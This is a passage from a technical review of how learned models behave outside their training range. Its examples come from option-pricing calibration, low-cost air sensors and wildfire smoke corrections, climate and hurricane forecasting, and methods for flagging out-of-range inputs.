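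Büchel and colleagues also propose a more cautious approach, in which the network supplies only the starting point and the bank's existing optimiser finishes the calibration with the exact formula. An error in the network would then mostly slow the calibration, although a bad starting point could still lead a local optimiser to a poor solution. In a trial on the later period, starting from the global search's answer cut the local optimiser's function evaluations from 253 a day to 161. That trial used the network for both stages, so it measured the reduction in computation but didn't test whether finishing with the exact formula protects against the network's errors.

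### Realistic samples with a uniform buffer

Uniform sampling wastes most of its draws when a model has many inputs. Baschetti, Bormetti and Rossi (2025), in *Joint deep calibration of the 4-factor PDV model*, tried a compromise. In their model, the volatility of the S&P 500 share index depends on the index's recent path. The model has ten parameters and four factors, which are weighted averages of past returns or squared returns. The network takes all fourteen as inputs, along with an option's maturity and strike (the price at which its owner may buy).

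For most of the training data, they drew parameters from chosen intervals and calculated the factors from real index histories, starting at random dates. To exclude unrealistic option prices, they kept a set of these values only if, at every maturity, the implied volatility at the lowest strike was below 60% and less than 1.5 times that at the highest strike. This concentrates the training examples on markets that resemble real ones.

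During calibration, the optimiser may try parameters that the filter removed. The network's prices there can be wrong, and so can their slope, which the optimiser uses to choose its next step. Baschetti and colleagues therefore added a "uniform buffer" of unfiltered parameter sets drawn evenly from the whole box. The buffer made up about 15% of the 400,000 sets. They recommend 15% to 20%, because a larger buffer would leave too few examples of realistic markets.

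The buffer contains about 60,000 sets. Spread over fourteen inputs, that is equivalent to a grid with about 2.2 values per input, since $2.2^{14}$ is roughly 60,000. The buffer can roughly guide the optimiser's search, but it is unlikely to give accurate prices throughout the box. The published accuracy figures don't cover this region, because the researchers left unrealistic option prices out of the test set. They also don't include a comparison with a network trained without a buffer, so the buffer's benefit is plausible but hasn't been measured.

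In the calibration for 13 July 2016, one of Baschetti and colleagues' test days, a factor that tracks very recent returns reached 1.0856. This exceeded its upper bound in training, 0.88, by about 8% of the training interval's width. When they repriced the options with a high-precision simulation, the network's prices still fell within the simulation's 95% confidence bands.

The optimiser affected the factor indirectly, by choosing a decay rate $\lambda$. The factor is $\lambda$ times a weighted sum of past daily returns, and the weights on older returns shrink faster when $\lambda$ is larger. The fitted $\lambda$ of 59.31 was within its interval of 10 to 65 and gave the factor a memory of about four trading days. Limiting the parameters the optimiser chose therefore did not guarantee that every input to the network stayed in range.

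The result is encouraging, but it covers only one input on one day, slightly beyond one end of its training range. The pricing function is probably smooth there, and the network's activation function continues almost linearly, so a small overshoot should do little harm. Baschetti and colleagues say that they have no theoretical guarantee and that such events should be kept rare. They could have prevented this one by letting the optimiser choose the factors separately, within their training bounds, but that would abandon the model's central idea, that the factors reflect what the index has actually done.

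On the same day, the fitted value of $\beta_2$, which controls how strongly volatility responds to recent market activity, was 0.3500, the lower bound of its sampling interval. This suggests that the optimiser would have reached a lower value with a wider interval. The network reproduced the model's prices correctly, but the interval may have prevented a better calibration.

The test was not a forecast either, because the designers had already used data from the period they tested. The index histories in the training data came from 2009 to 2023, and the calibration dates from 2010 to 2023.

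### Rescaling market prices into the training range

Designers can sometimes bring an input into the training range instead of widening the range. In *Stochastic Volatility Model with Sticky Drawdown and Drawup Processes*, Liu, Jiang and Zhang (2025) trained a forward network for a model in which prices can linger at record highs and lows. They drew strikes from 50 to 131 because wider ranges for prices and strikes made training less accurate. They then applied the network to S&P 500 options from 2021 and 2022, when the index was in the thousands.

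They divided the index level, the strikes and the option prices by the same number. With the index at 4,500, dividing by 45 turns an option with a strike of 4,950 and a price of 90 into one with a strike of 110 and a price of 2 on an index at 100. In this model the change is exact, because measuring everything in units of 45 dollars doesn't alter the value of the contract. The method uses knowledge of the formula to bring real prices into the training range, so the network doesn't have to extrapolate.

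The divisor determines which strikes the network covers. If the rescaled index is 100, they run from 50% to 131% of the index level. If it is 60, they run from 83% to 218%, and many options with low strikes fall out of range. This matters because more than half of the options in the sample had strikes at least 3% below the index.

Liu, Jiang and Zhang found that different divisors gave different fitted parameters, although with a perfect network the divisor would make no difference as long as the options stayed in range. They also found that the fit got worse as the rescaled prices approached the edges of the training range. They therefore search for the best divisor each day, starting from the previous day's choice and changing the rescaled index level in steps of 10 until the calibration error stops falling.

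An analyst can test the network by pricing the same option with different divisors. The option's true price is the same at every scale, so any difference between the results is approximation error, and the analyst can measure it without knowing the true price. Choosing the divisor with the lowest calibration error is less safe, because it adds another adjustable number to each day's fit and may favour a scale at which the network's errors happen to offset the pricing model's.

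Over 2021, the new model's average error on the quotes used for fitting was 0.54%, compared with 0.74% for the Heston model. Pricing the next day's options with the same parameters raised the errors to 1.27% and 1.33%. In 2022, the new model's error was 0.70% on the fitted quotes and 1.79% on the next day's, compared with 1.11% and 1.99% for the Heston model. Most of the new model's advantage therefore disappeared within a day. Some of its better fit probably came from flexibility, since it has nine fitted parameters and the Heston model has five.

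Rescaling works only for inputs measured in money. The network's training range for the variance ended at 0.16, which corresponds to a volatility of 40% a year, and rescaling can't bring a more volatile market into range. The training range for the interest rate started at 1%, but the researchers used the one-year US Treasury yield, which stayed below 0.5% throughout 2021, so this input was out of range all year. It fell below the range by only about 3% of the range's width, and the fit to the quotes was good. That doesn't rule out an effect, because the search can compensate for a small pricing error by shifting other parameters.

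### Does synthetic training prepare a network for future markets?

Sridi and Bilokon recommend synthetic data as preparation for market conditions that have not yet occurred. Zadgar, Fallah and colleagues (2025) go further in *Deep Learning-Enhanced Calibration of the Heston Model*, writing that training on synthetic data instead of limited historical records lets a model generalise to "unseen and future market scenarios". They call this an anticipatory capability.

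Their experiments don't test the claim. The researchers describe a two-step method that uses a large synthetic data set, but they evaluate only two small networks fitted to observed quotes. The first takes an option's strike and returns a price, and the second takes the Heston model's price and corrects it. Both networks are fitted afresh to each data set, which contains options with a single expiry date. The networks have 97 and 78 adjustable weights, so it isn't surprising that they follow a curve of quotes more closely than a model with five parameters.

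Results vary even on held-out quotes from the same data set. For S&P 500 options in February 2025, the typical error was 0.98 on the quotes used for fitting and 0.55 on the held-out quotes. For Nasdaq-100 options a year later, it rose from 9.7 on the fitted quotes to 48.4 on the held-out ones. That was still well below the Heston model's 126.5, but a fivefold increase between neighbouring quotes gives little reason to expect accurate results in future markets.

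Zadgar and colleagues also criticise Hernandez's method for relying on historical training data, which they say makes it perform poorly when the market changes. The training examples were synthetic, but the criticism is partly right because their distribution came from a few hundred historical days. Hernandez's network had 150,000 synthetic examples and still deteriorated within about a year, so synthetic training alone is not enough, and performance also depends on where the examples lie.

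The claim combines two questions. The first is whether the network will reproduce the pricing model in new conditions. Büchel and colleagues provide reasonable evidence that a forward network can, as long as the new parameters and yield curves stay within the sampled region. The July 2016 case suggests that going slightly outside that region may do no harm. The second question is whether the pricing model will describe the new market. Synthetic data can't help with that, because the pricing model produced all the labels. The Trolle–Schwartz model fit the market poorly in March 2020, so a network that reproduced its formula perfectly would have fit poorly too.

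A back-test could address the first question with data that banks already have. Researchers would set the sampling intervals from one period, sort all later days by whether any input left its interval, and compare the network with the exact formula in each group. They could also split the days when every input was in range by whether the combination of inputs was familiar. None of these studies reports its errors this way, so the market evidence on inputs outside their intervals consists mainly of one day in July 2016 and a slightly low interest rate in 2021.

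## Records from the field: air sensors, climate models and weather forecasts

Low-cost air sensors are a clear example of learned models being used outside their training range. A user runs a sensor beside a trusted reference instrument for days or weeks, then fits a model that estimates the reference concentration from the sensor's signals. Later, the sensor may be exposed to pollution far above any level recorded in that period.

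### Calibrations that level off, and hybrids that take over

In *Calibration and assessment of electrochemical air quality sensors*, Hagan, Isaacman-VanWertz and colleagues (2018) calibrated nine sulfur dioxide sensors on the island of Hawai‘i, where volcanic plumes can raise the concentration from below 1 part per billion (ppb) to above 2,000. Their most accurate standard method was nearest-neighbour regression, which finds the 3 to 15 training records closest to the sensor's two voltages and the temperature, then averages their reference concentrations. An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the model's predictions level off near the highest concentrations in its training data, as a random forest's do.

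The researchers trained models only on readings below 50, 150 or 500 ppb, then tested them on the full range. Nearest-neighbour regression did badly at high concentrations in every case. Linear regression did about as well as it did when trained on all the data, except with the 50 ppb limit, where the readings covered too narrow a range to establish the sensor's sensitivity. But the linear model overestimated low concentrations in hot weather, because the sensor's response to temperature isn't linear.

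Their hybrid uses nearest neighbours below 50 ppb and the linear model above. Since nobody knows the true concentration in use, a classifier decides from the voltages and temperature which model to apply. With training data from the full range, the median errors across the nine sensors were:

| Model | Mean absolute error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 7.5 ppb | 9.9 ppb |
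| Nearest neighbours | 4.1 ppb | 7.1 ppb |
| Hybrid | 3.3 ppb | 7.0 ppb |

These figures show that the hybrid loses no accuracy when the training data are complete, but they don't measure its benefit outside the training range. To show that benefit, Hagan and colleagues plotted results for the restricted training sets, where the hybrid generally had the lowest root-mean-square error.

Malings, Tanzer and colleagues (2019), in *Development of a general calibration model and long-term performance evaluation*, built a similar hybrid from a random forest and a linear model, using data from 68 monitors in Pittsburgh. The hybrid switches to the linear model when the forest's estimate exceeds 90% of the highest training concentration. They fit the linear model only to the 15% of training examples with the highest concentrations, so that it follows the sensor's behaviour near the top of the range.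 The switch has to come before the maximum because a forest seldom predicts the highest value in its training data.

In tests at the calibration site, the hybrid's mean absolute error for nitrogen dioxide was 2.6 ppb, compared with 3.4 for linear regression. For carbon monoxide it was 52 ppb, compared with 60 for linear regression and 46 for the best quadratic model. But these tests involved little extrapolation. The highest carbon monoxide level at any monitor was 3,750 ppb in both the training and test periods.

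Nitrogen dioxide reached about 40 ppb at a monitor beside a highway, whereas the training maximum was between 19 and 31 ppb, depending on the monitor. The bias for this gas was worse at the highway and at a second site in the city than at the calibration site. The higher concentrations may be partly responsible, but traffic also changes the mixture of gases, and these sensors respond to more than one gas.

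A hybrid can help only if the sensor's signal keeps rising, so it would not rescue the factory carbon monoxide sensor above 15 ppm.

### A test in Denver with part of the range withheld

In *Limitations of Environmental Extrapolation*, Benjamin, Coffey and colleagues (2026) tested how well air sensor calibrations work outside the range they were trained on. They measured outdoor air in Denver during 2024 with two sensor packages placed beside reference monitors. They then sorted the readings by temperature, humidity or pollutant concentration, trained linear calibrations on the lowest, middle or highest 20%, 40% or 60%, and tested each calibration on the readings they had withheld.

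The models trained on the lowest 60% of concentrations imitate a common situation, in which the calibration period lacks the peaks. Here, bias is the average error, and random error is what remains after subtracting the bias:

| Pollutant and package | Bias in range | Bias above range | Random error in range | Random error above range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles, A (µg/m³) | 0.01 | 7.86 | 1.43 | 5.61 |
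| Fine particles, B (µg/m³) | −0.01 | 7.56 | 2.17 | 4.25 |
| Carbon monoxide, A (ppb) | 0.07 | 315 | 76 | 263 |
| Carbon monoxide, B (ppb) | −0.55 | 327 | 92 | 256 |

Models made much larger errors outside their training range for concentration than outside their range for temperature or humidity. For fine particles, the average absolute bias outside the range was 5.63 µg/m³ for concentration, compared with 1.41 µg/m³ for temperature and 1.78 µg/m³ for humidity. Pollution, temperature and humidity also vary together, so a model used outside one range may also be outside another.

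Benjamin and colleagues report that the linear models read too high above their training range and too low below it, which is puzzling. Noise in the sensor's signal should flatten the fitted line, making the models read too low above the range and too high below it. As with the brain scans, noise pulls estimates towards the training average, and the pull is stronger when the training range is narrow. A simple bend in the sensor's response can't explain the reported pattern either, because it would push the errors in the same direction above and below the range. The size of the errors therefore seems better established than their direction.

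Benjamin and colleagues also tried gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. When the training data lacked the highest particle concentrations, it did better than linear regression, even though its predictions level off outside the training range. The withheld readings came from ordinary city air, and many were probably only a little above the training limit, where a flat prediction causes limited error. In a volcanic plume or heavy smoke, linear regression could easily do better.

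### Wildfire smoke and the PurpleAir correction

PurpleAir sensors estimate fine particles, those up to 2.5 micrometres across, from scattered laser light. Thousands of households and agencies run them. Their raw readings are about 40% too high in most of the United States, so Barkjohn, Gantt and Clements (2021), in *Development and application of a United States-wide correction for PM2.5 data*, compared almost 12,000 daily averages from 50 sensors with regulatory instruments and derived

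$$C = 0.524\,R - 0.0862\,H + 5.75,$$

where $C$ is the corrected concentration in µg/m³, $R$ the raw reading and $H$ the relative humidity in percent. The correction reduced the root-mean-square error from 8 to 3 µg/m³. Barkjohn and colleagues fitted the sensor's reading as a function of the reference concentration and then solved for the concentration, which avoids most of the flattening described above.

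The highest daily average in their data was 109 µg/m³, and only 3.8% of the reference values exceeded 20 µg/m³. They considered a formula in which humidity also changes the slope, but saw little improvement and were unsure how it would behave at high concentrations. They chose the simpler formula partly for that reason.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began showing corrected PurpleAir data on a public fire map in August 2020. The fires that followed exposed the sensors to concentrations far above 109 µg/m³. Barkjohn, Holder and colleagues (2022), in *Correction and Accuracy of PurpleAir PM2.5 Measurements for Extreme Wildfire Smoke*, gathered hourly data from 27 sensors, 15 of them at sites affected by smoke. The original formula kept its average bias within 10% up to about 250 µg/m³, the start of the "Hazardous" category, but not at 500 µg/m³, the level at which California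 requires outdoor workers to wear respirators.

So the linear formula worked at more than twice the highest daily average behind it and then failed. The revised version keeps it for raw readings below 570. From 611 upward it uses

$$C = 0.000421\,R^2 + 0.392\,R + 3.44,$$

and between the two it blends the formulas. At a relative humidity of 50%, they give:

| Raw reading | 2021 formula | 2022 formula |
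|---|---|---|
| 200 | 106 µg/m³ | 106 µg/m³ |
| 500 | 263 µg/m³ | 263 µg/m³ |
| 611 | 322 µg/m³ | 400 µg/m³ |
| 716 | 377 µg/m³ | 500 µg/m³ |
| 1,000 | 525 µg/m³ | 816 µg/m³ |

Smoke that the newer formula places at the respirator limit would have appeared as 377 µg/m³ under the old one. The blending also magnifies small sensor errors in one range, where a 7% rise in the raw reading, from 570 to 611, raises the corrected value by a third, from 300 to 400. Barkjohn and colleagues placed this range between the two thresholds that matter for decisions, where such errors do the least harm.

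The corrected sensors agreed with the reference monitors' air-quality category 94% of the time. When the monitors showed "Hazardous" air, the sensors showed a lower category 12% of the time. Only 5 of the 15 smoke sites met the EPA's performance targets for hourly averages. Some of this disagreement may reflect real differences in the air, because a sensor and its monitor could be up to about 3 km apart. The reference monitors' readings are also less certain in dense smoke.

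The new formula is also limited, because only five sensors recorded concentrations above 500 µg/m³, and the readings above about 750 came from three. At those levels, sensors seemed to read lower in humid air. But humidity varied little at each of the three sites, so the researchers couldn't separate its effect from differences between sites. EPA's *Technical Approaches for the Sensor Data*, updated in August 2026, lists the extended correction as the one in use on the map.

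### Smoke, ageing and seasons as rival explanations

*A Network Calibration Approach Improves the Accuracy and Long-Term Stability* describes a sensor network in New York City whose particle calibration used no wildfire data. Its mean absolute error was 1.3 µg/m³ in ordinary conditions but rose to 7.4 µg/m³ during a wildfire period, when concentrations passed 350 µg/m³. The researchers attribute the increase to the composition of smoke particles, which scatter light differently. If so, a calibration could be wrong in smoke even at concentrations within its training range.

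The higher error should also be considered relative to the higher pollution. In ordinary conditions, an error of 1.3 µg/m³ was about 14% of the average concentration. An error of 7.4 µg/m³ would be a smaller percentage if smoke raised the average above roughly 53 µg/m³.

Mislabelled data can produce what look like extrapolation errors. PurpleAir sensors report two versions of each particle concentration, and at high levels one is 50% above the other. PurpleAir had the two labels swapped until late 2019. The paper describing a correction used in Canada named the wrong version, as the researchers later announced. Anyone who applied the correction to the version named in the paper would have got small errors in clean air and large ones in smoke.

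Ageing is harder to notice, because it can cause large errors while every input stays in range. Malings and colleagues found that some sensors in use since 2016 responded about half as strongly as new ones bought in 2018. A sensor that has lost half its response gives roughly the same signal at 40 ppb of a gas as it gave at 20 ppb during calibration, so the model returns about 20 ppb, which looks like an ordinary reading. Malings and colleagues also found that calibrations from one year did worse on the next year's data for every gas they compared, and they recommend recalibrating at least once a year.

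Ageing is not always this fast. Hagan and colleagues saw no loss of sensitivity over 18 weeks, although the manufacturer's estimate of a 50% loss in two years would imply a loss of about a tenth in that time. They also moved two sensors from their calibration site to a cleaner, warmer town. One had a root-mean-square error of 6.9 ppb there, which was lower than the 9.6 ppb of a sensor that stayed behind but higher than the town's average concentration of about 6 ppb. The calibration had lasted two days and included no air below 1 ppb, so the moved sensor often worked below its training range.

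*How Accurate Are Low-Cost Air Quality Sensors?* (2026) reports on ten months of measurements at two London sites. A nitrogen dioxide calibration based on data from April to October did not fit the data from November to February at either site. Cold weather may have taken the readings outside the calibration's training range, but the sensors had also aged, and winter air contains a different mixture of gases. Calibrations for fine particles transferred fairly well between the two sites, losing at most 0.18 in $R^2$. For these particles, a linear formula with temperature and humidity did as well as machine learning.

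### Climate models in a warmer world

A global climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes that are usually much wider than a cloud, so it needs an approximate rule for how clouds and rising air affect each box. Researchers have trained learned models to replace these rules, using output from detailed simulations or from the existing rules as training data. Nobody has observations from a climate several degrees warmer, so researchers test how the learned models perform there by using simulations of a warmer climate.

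O'Gorman and Dwyer (2018), in *Using Machine Learning to Parameterize Moist Convection*, trained a random forest to imitate a conventional rule for rising moist air and ran it inside a simplified climate model. The forest reproduced the original climate well, including extreme rainfall. When trained only on that climate, it failed to reproduce the change to a warmer one, but it succeeded when trained on both.

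Training only on the warmer climate also worked, because air outside the tropics in the warm climate resembles tropical air in the cooler one. The warm simulation therefore contained examples of both, while the cooler simulation had nothing that resembled the warm tropics. The training domain depended on the full range of local conditions across the planet, and the global average temperature was a poor guide to it.

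Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine (2018) found a similar limit for neural networks in *Deep Learning to Represent Subgrid Processes in Climate Models*. Their network learned from a model that simulates clouds in more detail, and it ran stably for years in the climate it was trained on. When they warmed the sea surface by 4°C, its results became unrealistic. A network trained on both the original climate and the warmer one also handled the temperatures in between.

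A designer can instead change the input variables so that their values in a warmer climate stay within the training range. Near the surface, air at 27°C and 80% relative humidity contains about 18 grams of water vapour per kilogram. At 31°C and the same relative humidity, it contains about 23 grams. If the moistest training example had 20 grams, the warmer air would be outside the training range for grams per kilogram but well within the range for relative humidity.

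Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*. They replaced the amount of water vapour with relative humidity, and temperature with a measure of buoyancy (how readily air from near the surface would rise). They also rescaled the heat that evaporation carries upward. With these inputs, the learned models stayed accurate across a wide range of climates in three atmospheric models. The method resembles giving a network $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ instead of $x$, and it also depends on choosing the right transformation. Relative humidity works because it changes far less with warming than the amount of water vapour does.

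These accuracy figures come from offline tests, in which each prediction starts from conditions the simulator supplies. In a running climate model, the network's output affects its next input. Small errors can then build up and push the model into conditions absent from training, so good offline accuracy doesn't guarantee a stable simulation.

In *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2024) combined a conventional solver for large-scale air movement with learned components trained on past weather. The resulting model forecast weather accurately and could simulate decades of recent climate, but they report that it does not extrapolate to substantially different future climates. The learned components depend on the conditions in their training data, even though the solver's equations remain valid in a warmer world.

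### Hurricanes stronger than any in training

AI weather models learn from decades of reconstructed global weather, which contain few of the most intense storms. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the training data contain none. They trained one version of FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather, on all the data from 1979 to 2015, and another on the same data without tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest three of the five classes. They then tested both on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

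The two versions were about equally accurate for global weather overall, but the version trained without strong storms underestimated the strength of the Category 5 cyclones. An overall score would not have revealed this, because intense cyclones cover a tiny part of the globe for a small part of the year.

For other versions, the training data left out strong storms in only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These versions retained some skill for Category 5 storms in that basin, apparently because the network could apply what it had learned from intense storms elsewhere. A model may therefore be able to forecast a storm without precedent in one ocean if its training data include similar storms from another. A storm stronger than any in the training record would be a harder test.

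Removing storms from the training data isolates the effect of missing examples better than comparing different years does, because every version of the model is tested on the same storms. Missing examples are only one source of error in forecasts of storm strength. The reconstructed weather data has a fairly coarse grid, which blurs the small core of a cyclone and lowers its peak winds, so even a model trained on every storm learns from intensities that are too low.

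AI hurricane forecasts have a strong operational record, including in the 2026 season. This is compatible with the results of Sun and colleagues, because operational models train on strong storms and most new storms resemble earlier ones. A model can have an excellent seasonal average even if it would fail on the rare storm stronger than all earlier ones. To test this, researchers would have to score such storms separately, and a single season has very few.

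In *Numerical Models Outperform AI Weather Forecasts of Record-Breaking Extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) compared several AI models with a leading physics-based forecast on heat, cold and wind that broke local records. The AI models had larger errors on these events at nearly all forecast lengths, and they underestimated how often records would be broken and by how much. For heat and cold, the errors grew with the margin by which the event broke the record. But these were local records, and a temperature that is new in one place may be common in another, so the study doesn't measure how the models would handle a cyclone stronger than any in their training data.

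## Detecting out-of-range inputs and constraining the model there

Users can compare each new input with the training inputs before they rely on a prediction. Software makes this fairly easy. *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), a paper about a Python library for chemistry, describes eleven such checks, from simple bounding boxes to density methods.

### Bounds, leverage and distance

The simplest check is to store the lowest and highest training values of each input and flag anything outside that range. This takes almost no computation and would have flagged the urine concentration of 11.60 ml in the bacteria example. But it would miss the point (0.9, 0.1) in the example with two correlated inputs, because each coordinate is within its own range.

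Leverage measures how far an input lies from the centre of the training data, relative to their spread. For a straight line fitted to $n$ points, the leverage of a new input $x_0$ is

$$h_0 = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_0 - \bar x)^2}{S_{xx}}, \qquad S_{xx} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \bar x)^2.$$

The formula comes from the uncertainty in the line's height and slope. A least-squares line passes through the point of averages, so its prediction is $\bar y + b(x_0 - \bar x)$, where $b$ is the slope. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, then $\bar y$ has variance $\sigma^2/n$ and $b$ has variance $\sigma^2/S_{xx}$. Their errors are uncorrelated, so the prediction has variance $\sigma^2 h_0$. A new observation has its own noise, so the error in predicting it has variance $\sigma^2(1 + h_0)$.

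Suppose the carbon monoxide line came from 16 readings, one at each whole number from 0 to 15 ppm. Then $\bar x = 7.5$ and $S_{xx} = 340$, and the leverage is

$$\frac{1}{16} + \frac{7.5^2}{340} \approx 0.23 \ \text{ at 15 ppm}, \qquad \frac{1}{16} + \frac{22.5^2}{340} \approx 1.55 \ \text{ at 30 ppm}.$$

With noise of 0.4 ppm, roughly what an $R^2$ of 0.99 implies, the 95% prediction interval is ±0.95 ppm at 15 ppm and ±1.37 ppm at 30 ppm. The interval at 30 ppm runs from 22.8 to 25.6 ppm, far above the assumed plateau of about 11.5 ppm, but it is less than half a ppm wider on each side than at 15 ppm, where the line was still accurate.

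The interval misses the true value because it is derived for a straight-line relationship. Leverage depends only on the inputs, so it can't reflect a bend in the outputs. Taking ten readings at each concentration would narrow the interval at 30 ppm to ±0.85, but it would still be centered on the same wrong value.

Leverage is still useful as a warning. A common rule in chemistry flags any input with more than three times the average leverage. For a straight line the cut-off is $6/n$, or 0.375 here, which flags concentrations above about 17.8 ppm. The rule catches 30 ppm but misses concentrations between 15 and 17.8 ppm, where the sensor has already levelled off.

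With several inputs, the Mahalanobis distance takes correlations into account:

$$D^2 = (x_0 - \bar x)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x_0 - \bar x),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs. In a linear regression with an intercept, the leverage is $1/n + D^2/(n-1)$, so the two measures rank inputs identically. For the two inputs with a correlation of 0.9, the points (0.9, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) are equally far from the centre in ordinary distance. Their Mahalanobis distances are about 1.4 and 6.2, so this check catches the empty corner that the per-input bounds missed.

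Both measures describe the training data by a centre and a covariance matrix, which suits a roughly elliptical cloud of points. If the points are spread evenly around a circle, the middle of the circle has a distance of zero, the lowest possible, even though it contains no training data.

### Density and nearest neighbours

Density estimates handle the circle correctly, and some evidence suggests that they predict error. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) applied the kernel density method of Schultz and colleagues to a model of the energy needed to remove an electron from a material's surface. As the distance from the training data rose, the model's errors grew and its error bars became less reliable. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) describes a related measure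 that chooses the number of neighbours separately for each point. This measure also correlated with prediction errors.

These trends are averages, and the prediction at a distant point can still be accurate. *A Hybrid Gaussian Process-Extreme Gradient Boosting Machine Learning Framework* (2026) predicts how far imperfections reduce the load a thin spherical shell can carry. The researchers sorted the samples into five groups by distance to the nearest neighbour. Most of the model's errors were within about 0.08 of zero, even in the most isolated fifth. These samples lay within the region the experiments covered, so the test is better evidence about gaps in the data than about inputs far outside it.

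A distance also depends on how the analyst scales the inputs, and it doesn't account for how much each input affects the output. A point can be far from the data along an input that has no effect, or very close to the data but just past a sharp bend in the response, such as a concentration of 16 ppm for the carbon monoxide sensor.

None of these checks helps when a user converts that sensor's readings back into concentrations, because a saturated reading looks like an ordinary one. The user needs either a second instrument or a rule for reporting any reading near the ceiling as "at least 15 ppm".

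### Disagreement among models

An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same task with some deliberate variation, such as different starting weights or resampled data. Users often treat the spread of its predictions as an estimate of the error. For $S$ models with predictions $f_s$, average $\bar f$ and true value $y$,

$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s}(f_s - y)^2 = (\bar f - y)^2 + \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s}(f_s - \bar f)^2.$$

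The last term is the disagreement, which a user can calculate without knowing $y$. The squared error of the average prediction remains unknown, and it can be large when every member makes the same mistake. This happens with a random forest trained on $x^2$ between −3 and 3. Every tree's prediction is constant past 3, so the trees disagree no more at 6 than at 3, while the error grows from near zero to about 27.

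Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, compared four kinds of ensemble, each with 100 neural network models that predict the energy of carbon atoms from their arrangement. They made the ensembles by resampling the training data, switching off random units, varying the starting weights, or saving the same network at different stages of training. On held-out data similar to the training set, all four were accurate, but in three of them the spread of the predictions was only weakly correlated with the error. The correlation was stronger in the ensemble trained on resampled data, though its spread often understated the error.

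They then stretched and compressed perfect crystals by up to 10% and compared the predictions with quantum-mechanical calculations. For graphene and graphite, the ensembles did well near the natural spacing, but under larger strains the error often grew faster than the spread. They did much worse for diamond, where most of the reference energies fell outside the one-standard-deviation bands. As the diamond crystal was stretched, the predicted energy flattened out when it should have risen, and the spread stayed small.

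The training set included 759 diamond configurations, but when Kurniawan and colleagues plotted these in two dimensions alongside the atomic arrangements in the test, the two sets barely overlapped. Every ensemble member was also a tanh network of the same design, so a shared tendency to level off may be part of the explanation.

Other studies find that estimated uncertainty is related to error, though often weakly. *RetroTAC* (2026) scores how easily chemists could make certain complex drug molecules. For three ensembles tested on 1,854 molecules, the rank correlation between error and disagreement among each ensemble's members was between 0.33 and 0.37. This was not a test outside the training range, where the relationship could be weaker. *Data-driven approach to the design of complexing agents for trivalent transuranium elements* (2025) trained a model to predict a variance along with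 each value, and defined the applicability domain by a cut-off on that variance. Most of the largest errors fell outside the domain.

An ensemble can also account for a wrong model form. *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) builds one for models too simple to fit their data exactly. The range of predictions from its 500 members missed the reference energies in only 2.1% of cases and the reference forces in 3.3%. But this approach relies on misfit in the training data, and the carbon monoxide line has hardly any because it fits the data closely below 15 ppm.

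A model can give suitably wide uncertainty intervals for out-of-range inputs and still make predictions too inaccurate to use. *SPARC* (2026) trained a model of catalyst activity on 406 records with low cobalt levels and tested it on 56 with higher levels. The average predicted standard deviation was 2.9 times as large on the new records, and the 90% intervals contained all 56 true values. However, the $R^2$ was −7.7, so the squared error was almost nine times what it would have been if every prediction had been the average activity of the new records.

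### What existing rules require

The OECD's validation principles for models that predict a chemical's properties from its structure require each model to have a defined applicability domain. This lets regulators see the model's limits. However, the OECD's guidance lets developers choose how to define the domain, commonly by leverage, distance or density, so two developers can draw quite different boundaries around the same data.

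Under ICH M10, a 2022 international guideline on measuring drugs in blood and other biological samples, a laboratory fits a calibration curve to standards of known concentration, and the highest standard sets the upper limit. The laboratory dilutes any sample above this limit, measures it again and multiplies the result by the dilution factor. For example, if the upper limit is 100 ng/ml and a sample measures 40 ng/ml after a tenfold dilution, its original concentration is 400 ng/ml. The laboratory must have shown beforehand that dilution works, with at least five replicates at each dilution factor and an average within 15% of the true value.

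Diluting a sample to bring its concentration into the training range turns extrapolation into interpolation, much like dividing share prices to bring them into a network's training range. It relies on knowing that a tenfold dilution reduces the concentration tenfold. Many learned models have no equivalent, because what they measure or predict, such as a hurricane, can't be scaled down this way.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft annex on AI, Annex 22, to its rules on drug manufacturing. For critical uses, the draft allows only models that no longer learn and always give the same output for the same input. Manufacturers would have to describe the inputs they expect, including rare variations, and then monitor whether the inputs in use still fit that description. The draft lets manufacturers choose the metric, so the weaknesses of each check still matter.

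### Networks with imposed asymptotics

A check can trigger a refusal or a slower calculation, but some users need an immediate answer outside the data. Antonov, Konikov and Piterbarg (2020), in *Neural Networks with Asymptotics Control*, build the answer into the model. An asymptote is the simple form that a function approaches at very large or very small inputs. Their method has two steps:

1. Construct a smooth function from joined cubic polynomials (a spline) that has the same asymptotes as the pricing function.
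2. Train a network on the difference between the two, with a special layer that forces the network's output to zero far from the data.

Far outside the training data, the prediction is therefore just the asymptote. In *How can our knowledge of asymptotics translate into control*, Antonov gives stress testing as a main use, because stress scenarios routinely go beyond the training range. He considers wider sampling an incomplete solution, partly because nobody knows which values will occur in the future. The Risk.net article *Setting boundaries for neural networks* reports that the three researchers demonstrated the method on SABR, a common volatility model, because they could calculate its true values for any inputs.

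Routray and Hientzsch (2024), in *Enforcing asymptotic behavior with DNNs for approximation and regression in finance*, use a simpler construction. With one input and chosen limits $L$ and $U$, the prediction between them is

$$f(x) = A(x) + N(x)\,\frac{(x-L)^2 (x-U)^2}{LU},$$

where $A$ is the asymptotic function, extended smoothly across the middle, and $N$ is an ordinary network. The fraction and its slope are both zero at $L$ and $U$, so the pieces join smoothly. Outside the limits, $f(x) = A(x)$ and the network has no influence.

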